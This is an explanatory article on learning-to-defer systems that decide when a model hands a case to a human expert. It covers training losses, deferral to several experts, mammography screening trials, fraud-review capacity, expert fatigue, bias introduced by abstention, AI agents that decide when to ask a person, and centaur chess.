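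Suppose the correct cut-off is 0.37 for flat lesions and 0.67 for raised ones, but the classifier can use only one cut-off. Of 1,000 lesions, 600 are raised, and scores are spread evenly in both groups. The dermatologist is always right about raised lesions and wrong about 20% of flat ones. For simplicity, the deferral rule can send her either type, both or neither.

If the clinic trains the classifier first, the classifier learns a cut-off of 0.67. This gives 120 errors, all on flat lesions, whereas a cut-off of 0.37 would give 180, all on raised ones. The best rule for this classifier is to send the dermatologist the flat lesions, and she gets 80 of them wrong. If the clinic trains the classifier and the rule together, the classifier learns a cut-off of 0.37 and the dermatologist takes the raised lesions. Neither she nor the classifier then makes any errors, but she has to examine 600 lesions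 instead of 400.

Mozannar and Sontag use a similar example, and their experiments show when joint training matters. In 200 trials with simple artificial data and a limited classifier, joint training was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than comparing the confidence of two separately trained models. With only 2,000 training images from a standard collection of small photographs, and a simulated expert who was perfect on half of the ten classes, it reached 70.12% accuracy against 62.33%. With the full training set, its average advantage over a range of simulated experts was about one point.

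They also used answers from real people to imitate an average human annotator, who labelled 95.22% of the photographs correctly. The combined system was 96.29% accurate with joint training and 95.09% accurate when it compared confidence. But joint training deferred 48% of the photographs to the annotator instead of 21%, which more than doubled the human work.

A jointly trained classifier can also be bad at the cases it normally defers. In the example with flat and raised lesions, if the dermatologist were ill and the clinic let the classifier decide the raised lesions, the cut-off of 0.37 would needlessly refer 180 of the 600. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training objective that rewards the classifier for correct answers on all cases, including those it will defer.

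### Why training needs a substitute loss

The system loss is hard to minimise because it counts errors. Moving the clinic's cut-off from 0.400 to 0.401 usually changes no answers, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which way to move it. Most training methods need a smooth measure that changes a little with every adjustment. Punzi and colleagues explain that a substitute loss should be easy to minimise and have its minimum close to that of the real one.

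Mozannar and Sontag's substitute treats "defer" as an additional label. For each lesion, the model divides a total of 1 among "refer", "do not refer" and "defer", and chooses the one with the largest share. If p(y) is the share for the correct label and p(defer) the share for deferral, the loss on one training example is:

−log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

The first term always rewards the model for giving the correct label itself, while the second rewards deferral only when the expert was right. Averaged over many similar lesions, the loss is smallest when each share is proportional to how often that choice would be right. Suppose that for an unusual lesion, "refer" is correct 70% of the time, "do not refer" 30%, and the dermatologist 90%. Dividing each rate by their sum of 1.9 gives shares of 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the model correctly defers to the dermatologist.

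A substitute loss is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the real loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their substitute is consistent and that a loss based on the one from Madras and colleagues is not. The latter compares the classifier's training loss, which shrinks steadily as the classifier fits its data, with the expert's errors, which stay the same. In the experiment with small photographs, the system trained on this loss learned never to defer to the expert.

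Consistency doesn't make the estimates precise. For a routine lesion that needs referral, the ideal shares are about 0.50 (0.98/1.95) for "refer" and 0.49 (0.95/1.95) for "defer". A small error in the estimates could send the case to the dermatologist unnecessarily. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) mentions a later correction for cases where losses of this type underfit the data.

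### The exact method

Consistency is defined over all possible functions, but no real model can represent all of them. A consistent loss can therefore lead a limited model to a bad solution even when a perfect one is available. Mozannar and colleagues studied this problem for linear classifiers combined with linear deferral rules.

They proved that the problem is hard even when some pair of boundaries makes no errors. If a widely held assumption of complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%. Without an expert, an efficient algorithm can find a linear classifier that makes no errors, if one exists. The problem with an expert is harder because the algorithm must find both boundaries at once.

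An exact solution is still possible for moderate amounts of data. The method gives each training case two yes-or-no variables, r, which is 1 if the expert gets the case, and t, which is 1 if the classifier is wrong about it. A classifier error counts only if the case stays with the model, so it would normally be written as the product (1 − r) · t. Because both variables are 0 or 1, this product equals the larger of 0 and t − r, which lets standard optimisation software solve the problem. The clinic could also limit the number of deferrals. But 1,000 lesions already require 2,000 of these variables, and the method takes too long on large datasets.

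Mozannar and colleagues therefore also designed a new substitute loss:

−2 · log(p(y) + 1{m = y} · p(defer))

Suppose the expert is right and the model gives "defer" a share of 0.99 and the correct label a share of 0.01. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is about 4.6, because it penalises the model for not giving the answer itself. The new loss is zero, because either choice would lead to a correct decision. The classifier therefore need not be accurate on cases that the expert handles well. If the model can represent a perfect solution and satisfies a mild technical condition, minimising the new loss finds one. This property is called *realizable consistency*.

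On artificial data where the best achievable error was 7.5%, the exact method reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. On real datasets, the new loss did about as well as the best existing methods. It seems to help mainly with simple models, which may suit clinics that have few expert decisions to learn from.

The paper left open whether any substitute loss could have both kinds of consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that they answered this in 2024 with a family of losses that has both.

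### Several experts, and what to show them

With several experts, the rule sends each case to the model or to one of the experts, whichever has the lowest expected cost. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* extended two consistent losses to this setting, and Mao and colleagues added losses that also have realizable consistency.

An expert can be useful without being good overall. Suppose the dermatologist's colleague gets 20% of ambiguous lesions wrong and 15% of all others. He would make 155 errors on the 1,000 lesions, more than either the dermatologist or the model. But if he took only the ambiguous ones, total errors would fall from 79 to 54.

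Mao and colleagues also cover adding a deferral rule to a finished model. This matters more as models grow, because retraining a large one for a single clinic may cost too much. Soen and colleagues' method for finished models estimates which kinds of cases suit the model and which suit the expert, then defers a case if it looks more typical of the expert's. It performed about as well as other methods and held up better across different kinds of corrupted data. The clinic could also change the share of deferred cases without retraining the rule.

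The rule can also choose what information the expert receives. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose an expert and an extra source of information together, before seeing what the source contains. Suppose the clinic considers taking a close-up photograph as undesirable as 0.10 errors. The photograph is worth taking for ambiguous lesions if it reduces the dermatologist's error rate on them from 45% to 25%, but not for unusual lesions if it reduces her error rate only from 10% to 8%.

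Multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information can give the wrong answer. In an example from Montreuil and colleagues, one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But one version of the multiplied loss rates each expert at twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. This method chooses the second expert because the first expert's rating includes the high cost of an option that nobody would use.

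Their own method estimates how often each combination fails when a reference expert is right and when the expert is wrong. If a combination fails on 10% of the cases the expert gets right and 60% of those the expert gets wrong, and the expert is wrong on 20% of cases, the combination fails on 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% overall. The gains in their experiments were small. On a fact-checking task, for example, the average cost fell from 0.584 to 0.576 at one level of fees. All the "experts" were programs, so the results don't show how a person would respond to the extra information.

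### Deferral without training

A learned rule depends on the experts whose answers it learned from. If the dermatologist leaves, the clinic may need hundreds of decisions from her successor before it can train a new rule. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) avoids this with conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. The method uses separate labelled cases to decide how large the sets must be to contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. That rate is an average over all cases, so the sets may omit the correct label more often for a rare type of lesion.

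With the labels "urgent", "routine" and "no referral", the procedure would work like this:

1. The software computes the set of plausible labels for a lesion.
2. If the set contains one label, the system accepts it.
3. If it contains several, such as "urgent" and "routine", the software looks up how well each expert has told those particular labels apart in the past.
4. The expert with the best record on them decides the case.

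If the clinic changes experts, it only has to replace a table of past answers. In tests on photographs labelled by thousands of people, the method reached 99.57% accuracy with a model that scored 92.39% alone. Choosing the most accurate available person for each photograph in hindsight gave 98.95%.

Bary and colleagues also report up to 11 times less work per person consulted, but this is mostly because the system spread the work over many people. At its most accurate setting, it still sent about 5,600 of 9,000 photographs to a person. The system also needs a good record of each person's answers, and with about 15 past examples per label, it fell below the hindsight figure.

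The method would not solve the clinic's original problem. With only "refer" and "do not refer", every uncertain set contains both labels, so the software would pick the dermatologist with the best overall record. It also defers whenever the model is uncertain, whether or not an expert would do better, so it would send her the ambiguous lesions. A record kept by label also would not show that a dermatologist who is good at urgent cases in general often misses pale melanomas.

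### When the deferral rule is unsure

All these methods rely on estimates of who is more accurate, and those estimates can be wrong. Suppose the clinic tested the model and the dermatologist on separate samples of 20 unusual lesions, and the model got six wrong and she got two. Their error rates are 30% and 10%, so her apparent advantage is 20 percentage points. But a rough 95% confidence interval runs from minus 4 to 44 points, so she might be no better than the model. With 200 lesions in each sample and the same error rates, the interval would narrow to between 12 and 28 points.

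*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the deferral rule itself. The rule can then output both "defer" and "don't defer" when both are plausible, or give a range for the estimate behind its choice. In the paper's experiments, using this uncertainty led to safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection. The clinic could send lesions for which the rule is uncertain to two dermatologists, or have both the dermatologist and the model judge them for a while and use the results to improve the estimates.

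## Divided workloads in clinics, fraud teams and AI agents

Most experiments on learning to defer used simulated experts, or answers that people had given earlier for some other purpose. Breast screening offers better evidence, because radiologists in several large studies have divided the reading of real mammograms with a model. In many screening programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all the women are healthy. A model that could reliably pick out the normal mammograms would save a lot of work.

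### Which readings the model replaced

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a rule with two thresholds on past German mammograms. The rule classed a mammogram as normal if the model's score was very low and as suspicious if it was very high, and sent the rest to a radiologist. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, a single radiologist caught 87.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women. The model alone did worse, at 84.6% and 91.3%. When the rule divided the mammograms between the model and the radiologist, the figures rose to 89.8% and 94.3%, and the model correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms without a radiologist.

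Leibig and colleagues only simulated this arrangement, however. They combined the model's confident answers with the radiologists' earlier decisions on the rest, assuming the radiologists would have decided the same way under the new arrangement. They also counted only cancers that screening had found at the time, so a cancer that both original readers missed could not appear in the results. Vara, the company that makes the model, funded the study and employed four of its six authors.

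Three later studies used models in real screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists could choose whether to use Vara's software, which tagged unsuspicious mammograms as normal and showed an alert if a radiologist had cleared a mammogram that it rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the software replaced no readings.

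*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Software scored the mammograms in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software therefore replaced the second reading for most women in that group (about 90%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*), but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

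AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in which the model replaced both radiologists' readings for mammograms it rated as low risk. Under this strategy, those mammograms counted as normal, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same mammograms.

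The table's MASAI figures come from the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Its Spanish trial figures come from France's Institut national du cancer and from cancer counts in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

| Study | Readings the model replaced | Cancers found per 1,000 women with AI | Cancers found per 1,000 women without AI | Change in reading workload |
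|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | None | 6.7 | 5.7 | Still two readings each |
| MASAI | The second reading for about 90% of women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 44.2% lower |
| Spanish trial | Both readings of low-risk mammograms | 7.3 | 6.3 | 63.6% lower |

The PRAIM figures depend on a large statistical correction. Some radiologists used the AI software to read mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which left a disproportionate share of the cancers in the comparison group. Before correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of mammogram and the pairs of readers that appeared in both groups, and this widened the difference. The result held up in several checks, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

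In PRAIM, the software and the radiologists each caught cancers that the other had missed. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving the normal-tagged mammograms unread would have reduced readings by 56.7% and still given a detection rate 16.7% higher than without AI. But this calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Those appear later as *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings, and PRAIM had no follow-up data on them yet.

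MASAI does have such data, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 compared with 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues aimed to rule out a 20% increase and narrowly succeeded.

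MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group. Based on its detection rates, AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been caught at a later screening. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The radiologists in the AI group also saw marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of the marks.

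In the Spanish trial, the AI strategy found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198. Standard reading also found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, including 11 in mammograms the software had rated as low risk. The researchers know about those 11 only because radiologists read the same mammograms for the comparison. A hospital using only the AI strategy would have sent the 11 women home without knowing it had missed their cancers.

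### Fraud review with too few analysts

An online payment company may have thousands of purchases to check each day but only enough analysts to review 5% of them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show that the assumptions of learning to defer can fit a real workplace badly.

Standard methods need the expert's answer to every training case. Fraud analysts can't provide this, and the cases they do answer aren't a random sample, because the company sends them the ones the model is least sure about. At the clinic, suppose the dermatologist has been getting the 200 lesions in every 1,000 that the model is least sure about. She gets 55 of these wrong, so her recorded error rate is 27.5%, although it would be 10% if she saw every lesion. A manager who compared 27.5% with the model's 11.9% might stop sending her lesions. A more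 careful rule would estimate her accuracy separately for each type of lesion, but there would still be no data on her accuracy with routine ones.

The standard methods also don't account for limits on people's time. If one analyst is better than all her colleagues at everything, a rule that assigns each case separately will send her every case. It would be better to give her only the cases where she makes the most difference.

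Suppose a visiting specialist has time for only 100 lesions. He misjudges 4% of unusual lesions and 15% of ambiguous ones, compared with 10% and 45% for the dermatologist. Without the limit, he would take all 300 lesions, of which 200 are unusual and 100 ambiguous. With it, he should take the ambiguous ones, even though he makes more mistakes on those, because his error rate is 30 percentage points lower than hers there and only 6 points lower on unusual lesions. If she takes the 200 unusual lesions, they make 15 + 20 = 35 errors in total. If he spends his time on unusual lesions instead, they make 59.

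Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best division always follows from putting a price on each decision-maker's time. Case x goes to the person or model a with the highest value of:

μₐ(x) − λₐ

Here μₐ(x) is the chance that a is right about case x, and λₐ is the penalty for using a's time. If the specialist's penalty is 0.20 and the dermatologist's is zero, the specialist scores 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76 on unusual lesions, below the dermatologist's 0.90. On ambiguous lesions the specialist scores 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65, above the dermatologist's 0.55. Nobody knows the right penalties in advance, so the algorithm raises a person's penalty while they are getting more than their share of cases and lowers it afterwards.

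Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, deal with both problems in a system for fraud alerts called DeCCaF. It needs only one analyst's answer per training case:

1. One model estimates how likely each alert is to be fraud.
2. Another model learns from the whole team's answers, with the analyst's identity as one of its inputs, and estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert.
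3. An optimisation program assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, so that the expected cost of mistakes is as low as possible and no analyst exceeds their limit.

DeCCaF applies the limits only at the last step, so the company can change them when somebody is on holiday without retraining anything. It reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. However, the nine analysts in each team were synthetic, because collecting answers from many real analysts would have been very expensive.

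Published accuracy figures can hide the capacity problem. Researchers often rank all their test cases together and defer, say, the top 20% to measure the system's performance at 80% coverage. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, point out that this is impossible when each case needs a decision as it arrives. They build the desired coverage into training instead. But that controls only the average, so on a day with many unusual lesions the dermatologist could still get more cases than she can handle.

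The cases can change too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers installed Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, they had to reset its thresholds because the new mammograms differed from the earlier ones. In a deferral system, a threshold that no longer fits the cases can send experts too many of them or almost none. Fraud is harder still because criminals change their methods in response to the system. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) present a method that switches between deferral policies depending on model uncertainty, and they report better results in fraud detection than existing methods.

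### Experts who get tired

A deferral rule that learns one error rate for an expert assumes that her accuracy stays the same throughout the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, a system that drops this assumption. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, compared with a typical 50.

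In FALCON's simulations, an expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. After the warm-up, her accuracy on case number n follows this curve:

accuracy = b + (p − b) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

p is her peak accuracy, b is the level it eventually falls to, m is the midpoint of the decline, and k controls its steepness. With one of their sets of values and a session of 200 cases, she starts at 90% and reaches almost 100% after ten cases. She is still at 98% after 50 cases, but falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

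Suppose the clinic's dermatologist followed this curve on unusual lesions, where the model is right 70% of the time. After 100 lesions, sending her another would hardly improve the decision, so the clinic should send her the lesions where she helps most before she gets tired. FALCON learns to do this by tracking how many cases she has already seen. It also learns to keep her total number of cases within a set range, so it can't get good results simply by giving her more work.

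FALCON beat methods that ignore fatigue in experiments with simulated experts. This isn't surprising, since the simulated experts tired in the way it was built to handle. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and doesn't let the expert recover until the next session. Real dermatologists take breaks, and one difficult lesion may tire them more than twenty easy ones. The results show that a rule can make use of fatigue when the fatigue follows a fairly predictable pattern, but a clinic would have to check whether its own staff tire that predictably.

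### Mistakes that leave no record

When an analyst at a payment company declines a purchase, the company doesn't learn whether it was fraudulent, because it can find out only by letting the purchase through. Leitão and colleagues discuss this as the problem of *selective labels*. Automation can create a similar gap.

Suppose the clinic learns the correct answer only for lesions that the dermatologist examines, perhaps because she orders a biopsy when she is unsure. The model decides 800 of every 1,000 lesions itself and gets 44 of them wrong, but the clinic's records show none of these errors. They do show that the model would have been wrong on 75 of the 200 lesions it passed to her. The clinic can therefore measure the model's accuracy only on the lesions that the model doesn't decide.

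Retraining can make this worse. If the clinic fills the gaps in its data with the model's own answers, the next version will learn those 44 errors as correct answers. If the clinic retrains only on the dermatologist's 200 lesions, the new version may get no more examples of pale melanoma, because the old version was always confident about them.

The simplest remedy is again to have the dermatologist check some lesions at random. At the model's error rate of 5.5%, she would need 53 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, which would take more than a quarter of the time she has for 200 lesions. The clinic could spread the checks over several months, but then a new fault would go unnoticed for longer.

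Fraud teams have another option because they see what happens to purchases they approve. Leitão and colleagues note that a company can compare decision-makers by how many purchases each declines and how much fraud each lets through. An analyst who declines fewer purchases and lets through less fraud is better, even though nobody knows how many honest customers she turned away. This comparison works only if the analysts get similar cases.

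### When the expert sees different cases

When a model removes the easy cases, experts see a very different mix. In PRAIM, screening detected cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women. If radiologists had read only the mammograms not tagged as normal, the rate would have been 14.2 per 1,000.

Removing some mammograms from a radiologist's workload may affect how she reads the rest, because people may adjust to what they usually see. She may become quicker to suspect cancer if she finds it more often, or look less carefully if she rarely finds any. In theory, her decisions about the remaining mammograms shouldn't change, because removing other women's images doesn't alter what these ones show.

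An extreme case at the clinic shows how much damage this could do. The dermatologist is used to referring 63% of patients, because the correct cut-off is 0.37. The software then sends her only lesions with scores between 0.30 and 0.40, of which 30% need referral. If she kept referring 63% out of habit, she would send about 330 of these 1,000 patients to hospital unnecessarily every year. If the software instead sent her only lesions with scores between 0.35 and 0.45, of which 80% need referral, the same habit would make her miss about 170 patients who need it.

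A deferral rule can go wrong for the same reason, because it learns the expert's error rates from the old mix of cases and then changes the mix. Leibig and colleagues' simulation couldn't measure this effect, since it reused decisions that radiologists had made while reading everything. PRAIM's calculation about leaving normal-tagged mammograms unread has the same weakness. The MASAI and Spanish results include any adjustments the radiologists made but don't show how large those were.

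### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Letting a model abstain usually makes its remaining answers more accurate on average, but one group of patients may get most of the improvement. Leitão and colleagues cite work by Jones and colleagues showing that abstaining can make existing biases worse.

Deferring the cases with the lowest confidence works poorly when the model is confidently wrong about one group. Suppose 900 of the clinic's 1,000 patients have light skin and 100 have dark skin, and the model gets 10% of the first group and 20% of the second wrong. The clinic defers the 200 lesions with the lowest confidence. Among patients with light skin, low confidence predicts mistakes well, so the 190 deferred lesions include 72 of the model's 90 errors. The model has seen few lesions on dark skin and is often confident when it is wrong about them. The clinic defers only ten of these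 lesions, which include one of the model's 20 errors.

| Patients | Model's error rate before abstention | Model's error rate on the lesions it keeps | Final error rate if the dermatologist gets 10% of deferred lesions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 10% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Dark skin | 20% | 21.1% | 20% |
| All | 11% | 4.6% | 5.7% |

The clinic has almost halved its overall error rate, but the rate for patients with dark skin has not improved. The gap between the groups has grown from 10 to about 16 percentage points. A manager who saw only the bottom row would see the improvement but not the wider gap.

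Raising the confidence threshold a little for patients with dark skin would send more of their lesions to the dermatologist but catch few of the model's mistakes, because it makes most of them with high confidence. The clinic could send all 100 of their lesions to the dermatologist, which would halve their error rate to 10% but leave her less time for other patients. It could also collect more training photographs, which takes longer but might fix the underlying problem.

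These gaps don't appear in every system. The researchers who tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms found no systematic differences between demographic groups. But they measured the model's accuracy as a reader, so their result doesn't show whether the gaps would stay small if a confidence threshold determined which women's mammograms a radiologist saw.

### Agents that decide when to ask

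An AI agent working on a long task may have to choose many times between acting alone and involving a person. An agent that asks often could be sensibly cautious or unable to do the job, so how often it asks isn't enough to judge it by.

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a maze game to tell these apart. A language model and a person each controlled a character, and the team won as soon as either character reached the target. Only one character could move per turn. The model chose whether to move its own character, ask the person to move in a particular direction, or let the person decide. The researchers varied which character started closer to the target, so they knew when involving the person would help.

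Three of the four models could solve nearly every maze alone. When the person was closer, these models involved the person in 77.5% to 82.5% of their first decisions. When the person had no advantage, the models almost always moved their own character. The weakest model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone. It asked the person to move in about 60% to 65% of turns, regardless of who was closer. Somebody who saw only its overall rate of involving people might have mistaken this for good teamwork.

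The game is much simpler than most real work. The models could see the whole maze and both characters, whereas an agent at work often has to guess what a person knows. The four people who played also co-wrote the paper. None of the models began by letting the person choose the direction. That made sense in a maze that only the model could see in full, but it would work badly for an agent working with an expert.

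Even an agent that knows when a person would help may have to consider how busy the person is. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can pass questions to experts with a waiting line. The model answers each question 20 times, and the system uses the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. It then passes the question on if the chance that the answer is right falls below:

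1 − M(b)/c

Here c is the cost of a wrong answer, b is the number of questions already waiting, and M(b) is the full cost of adding one more, including the delay to later questions. In the experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, an expert's review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. The experts finished a question in 35% of rounds. For the last question of the day, the system should ask an expert if no others are waiting and its answer has less than a 69% chance of being right. With three questions already waiting, that threshold drops to 44%. If the costs are set correctly, the system should therefore sometimes give a user an answer that is probably wrong. Setting those costs may be difficult when the question is about somebody's health.

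The system starts with no estimate of how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and it can measure accuracy only on the questions it passes to an expert, so an early error can go uncorrected. Suppose the model's answers at one level are right 60% of the time. There is a 22% chance that the first three an expert reviews are all correct. A system that relied on the average so far would then estimate the accuracy at 100%, stop passing on questions at that level, and get no further data to correct the estimate.

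Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. After three correct answers in a row, that estimate is only about 1%, so the system keeps sending questions to the experts. In a run of 100,000 questions, it would take 39 correct answers in a row to raise the estimate above 69%. The experts therefore answer more questions at the start, when the system has the most to learn.

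On one set of medical exam questions, the share of matching answers predicted accuracy poorly. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the better of two models was right only 79% of the time. A system that treated agreement as accuracy incurred 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best learning system. The same system did much better on maths questions, where agreement was a better predictor of accuracy.

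These experiments assume that the experts are always right, however long they have been working, and that the model's accuracy at each level of confidence never changes. Once the system starts accepting the model's answers at a given level, it stops sending those questions to the experts. If a new kind of question then made the answers worse, there would be no expert reviews to show the decline.

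## Two meanings of "centaur"

A clinic could have its dermatologist and the model work together on every case, as a centaur team, instead of dividing the cases between them. The name became popular in chess, where people began playing with help from computers in the late 1990s. Researchers now also use it for centaur models, which can make decisions without a person present. A clinic that bought "a centaur" might therefore get either software for its dermatologist to consult or a program trained on another dermatologist's past answers.

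### Chess with a computer at hand

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he tried a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a chess program during the game. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match doesn't show whether either man played better with his computer than the computer would have played alone, because no computer played alone.

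A 2005 tournament on the website Playchess did include computers playing alone. Its "freestyle" rules allowed any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with computers, and so did two Hydra machines, which were purpose-built chess supercomputers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both Hydras went out before the quarter-finals. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they beat a grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, and his colleague 2.5–1.5 in the final. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher than theirs. Without computers, the stronger player should win almost every game with a gap that size.

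Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer. More remarkably, he thought, they could also beat a strong player who had a machine and a worse process.

The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from agreement among their chess engines. Each explored different continuations, and they compared the promising ones on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They also knew what kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge.

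They did much of the work before the games. In the final they drew three games and won one. In the win they used an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of earlier games on the site. By move 16 they had more time on their clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used about six minutes. On move 23 they rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first in favor of one that forced Dobrov to misplace his queen.

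One tournament is weak evidence for this, especially when a single game decided the final. The winners' preparation, their three computers and their way of comparing moves could all have helped, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The results of later tournaments were also mixed. A team driven by Hydra won the second, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). In the sixth, a 32-processor machine playing by itself came first among 112 entrants and qualified for the final, as ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports. But *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that it finished only sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who had written Rybka, one of the strongest engines, won that final playing with his wife Iweta, an international master. He had also won the third tournament,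 so knowing an engine very well may have mattered more than having the fastest hardware.

### Whether the teams beat the engines

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) writes that the freestyle teams of 2005 to 2008 outperformed both the best people and the best machines alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan found the evidence less clear. He analyzed 850 performances by freestyle teams and about as many by engines from the same years, each covering at least 100 moves. He used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to evaluate every move.

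The teams were far ahead in the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, taking 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100. Regan also measured average error, meaning how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, and here the teams took slightly under half of the top places. They did no better when he scaled the errors to allow for the larger errors players make when one side is well ahead. Regan, Biswas and Zhou found in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* that this effect is much stronger for people than for computers.

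A team can match Stockfish's moves more often than an engine does and still have a larger average error. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 70 of 100 moves and loses 0.1 pawns on each of the other 30, while an engine matches on 60 and loses 0.05 pawns on each of the other 40. The team's average error is 0.03 pawns per move and the engine's is 0.02.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to the teams, because the engines with the smallest errors had two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. But many teams could consult more than one engine, which may partly explain their high match rate. The top 100 places also represent the best performances, and typical ones could look different.

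*"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, a 2024 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the person's main job was to choose which engine to follow when the engines disagreed. That choice stopped helping once engines became strong enough, and the post adds that a program can now make it. Researchers combined up to ten systems, starting from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

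Shoresh also replaces the person with a program. Freestyle players had reported that they could find their own relative strengths even when teamed with a superhuman engine, and Shoresh uses simulated teams to study how this might work. Each team combines Maia, a program that imitates human moves, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself.

### What a draw shows about the person

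Centaur teams still compete in correspondence chess, where players have almost unlimited time to think and the international federation allows engines. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, contrasts this with the fifth championship, which Hans Berliner won with 12 more wins than losses. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a win. The 34th world final began in December 2024, and by August 2026 the players had finished 54% of the games, all of them draws, according to Tani (2026) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

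The draws show that no finalist has yet gained enough over the others to win a game, but they don't show that the people contribute nothing. Each game is between two teams, so if both people improved their team's play by the same amount, the games could still end in draws. If a person occasionally stopped an engine from gradually getting into a lost position, the game would also end in a draw, and the results would not show that the person had helped.

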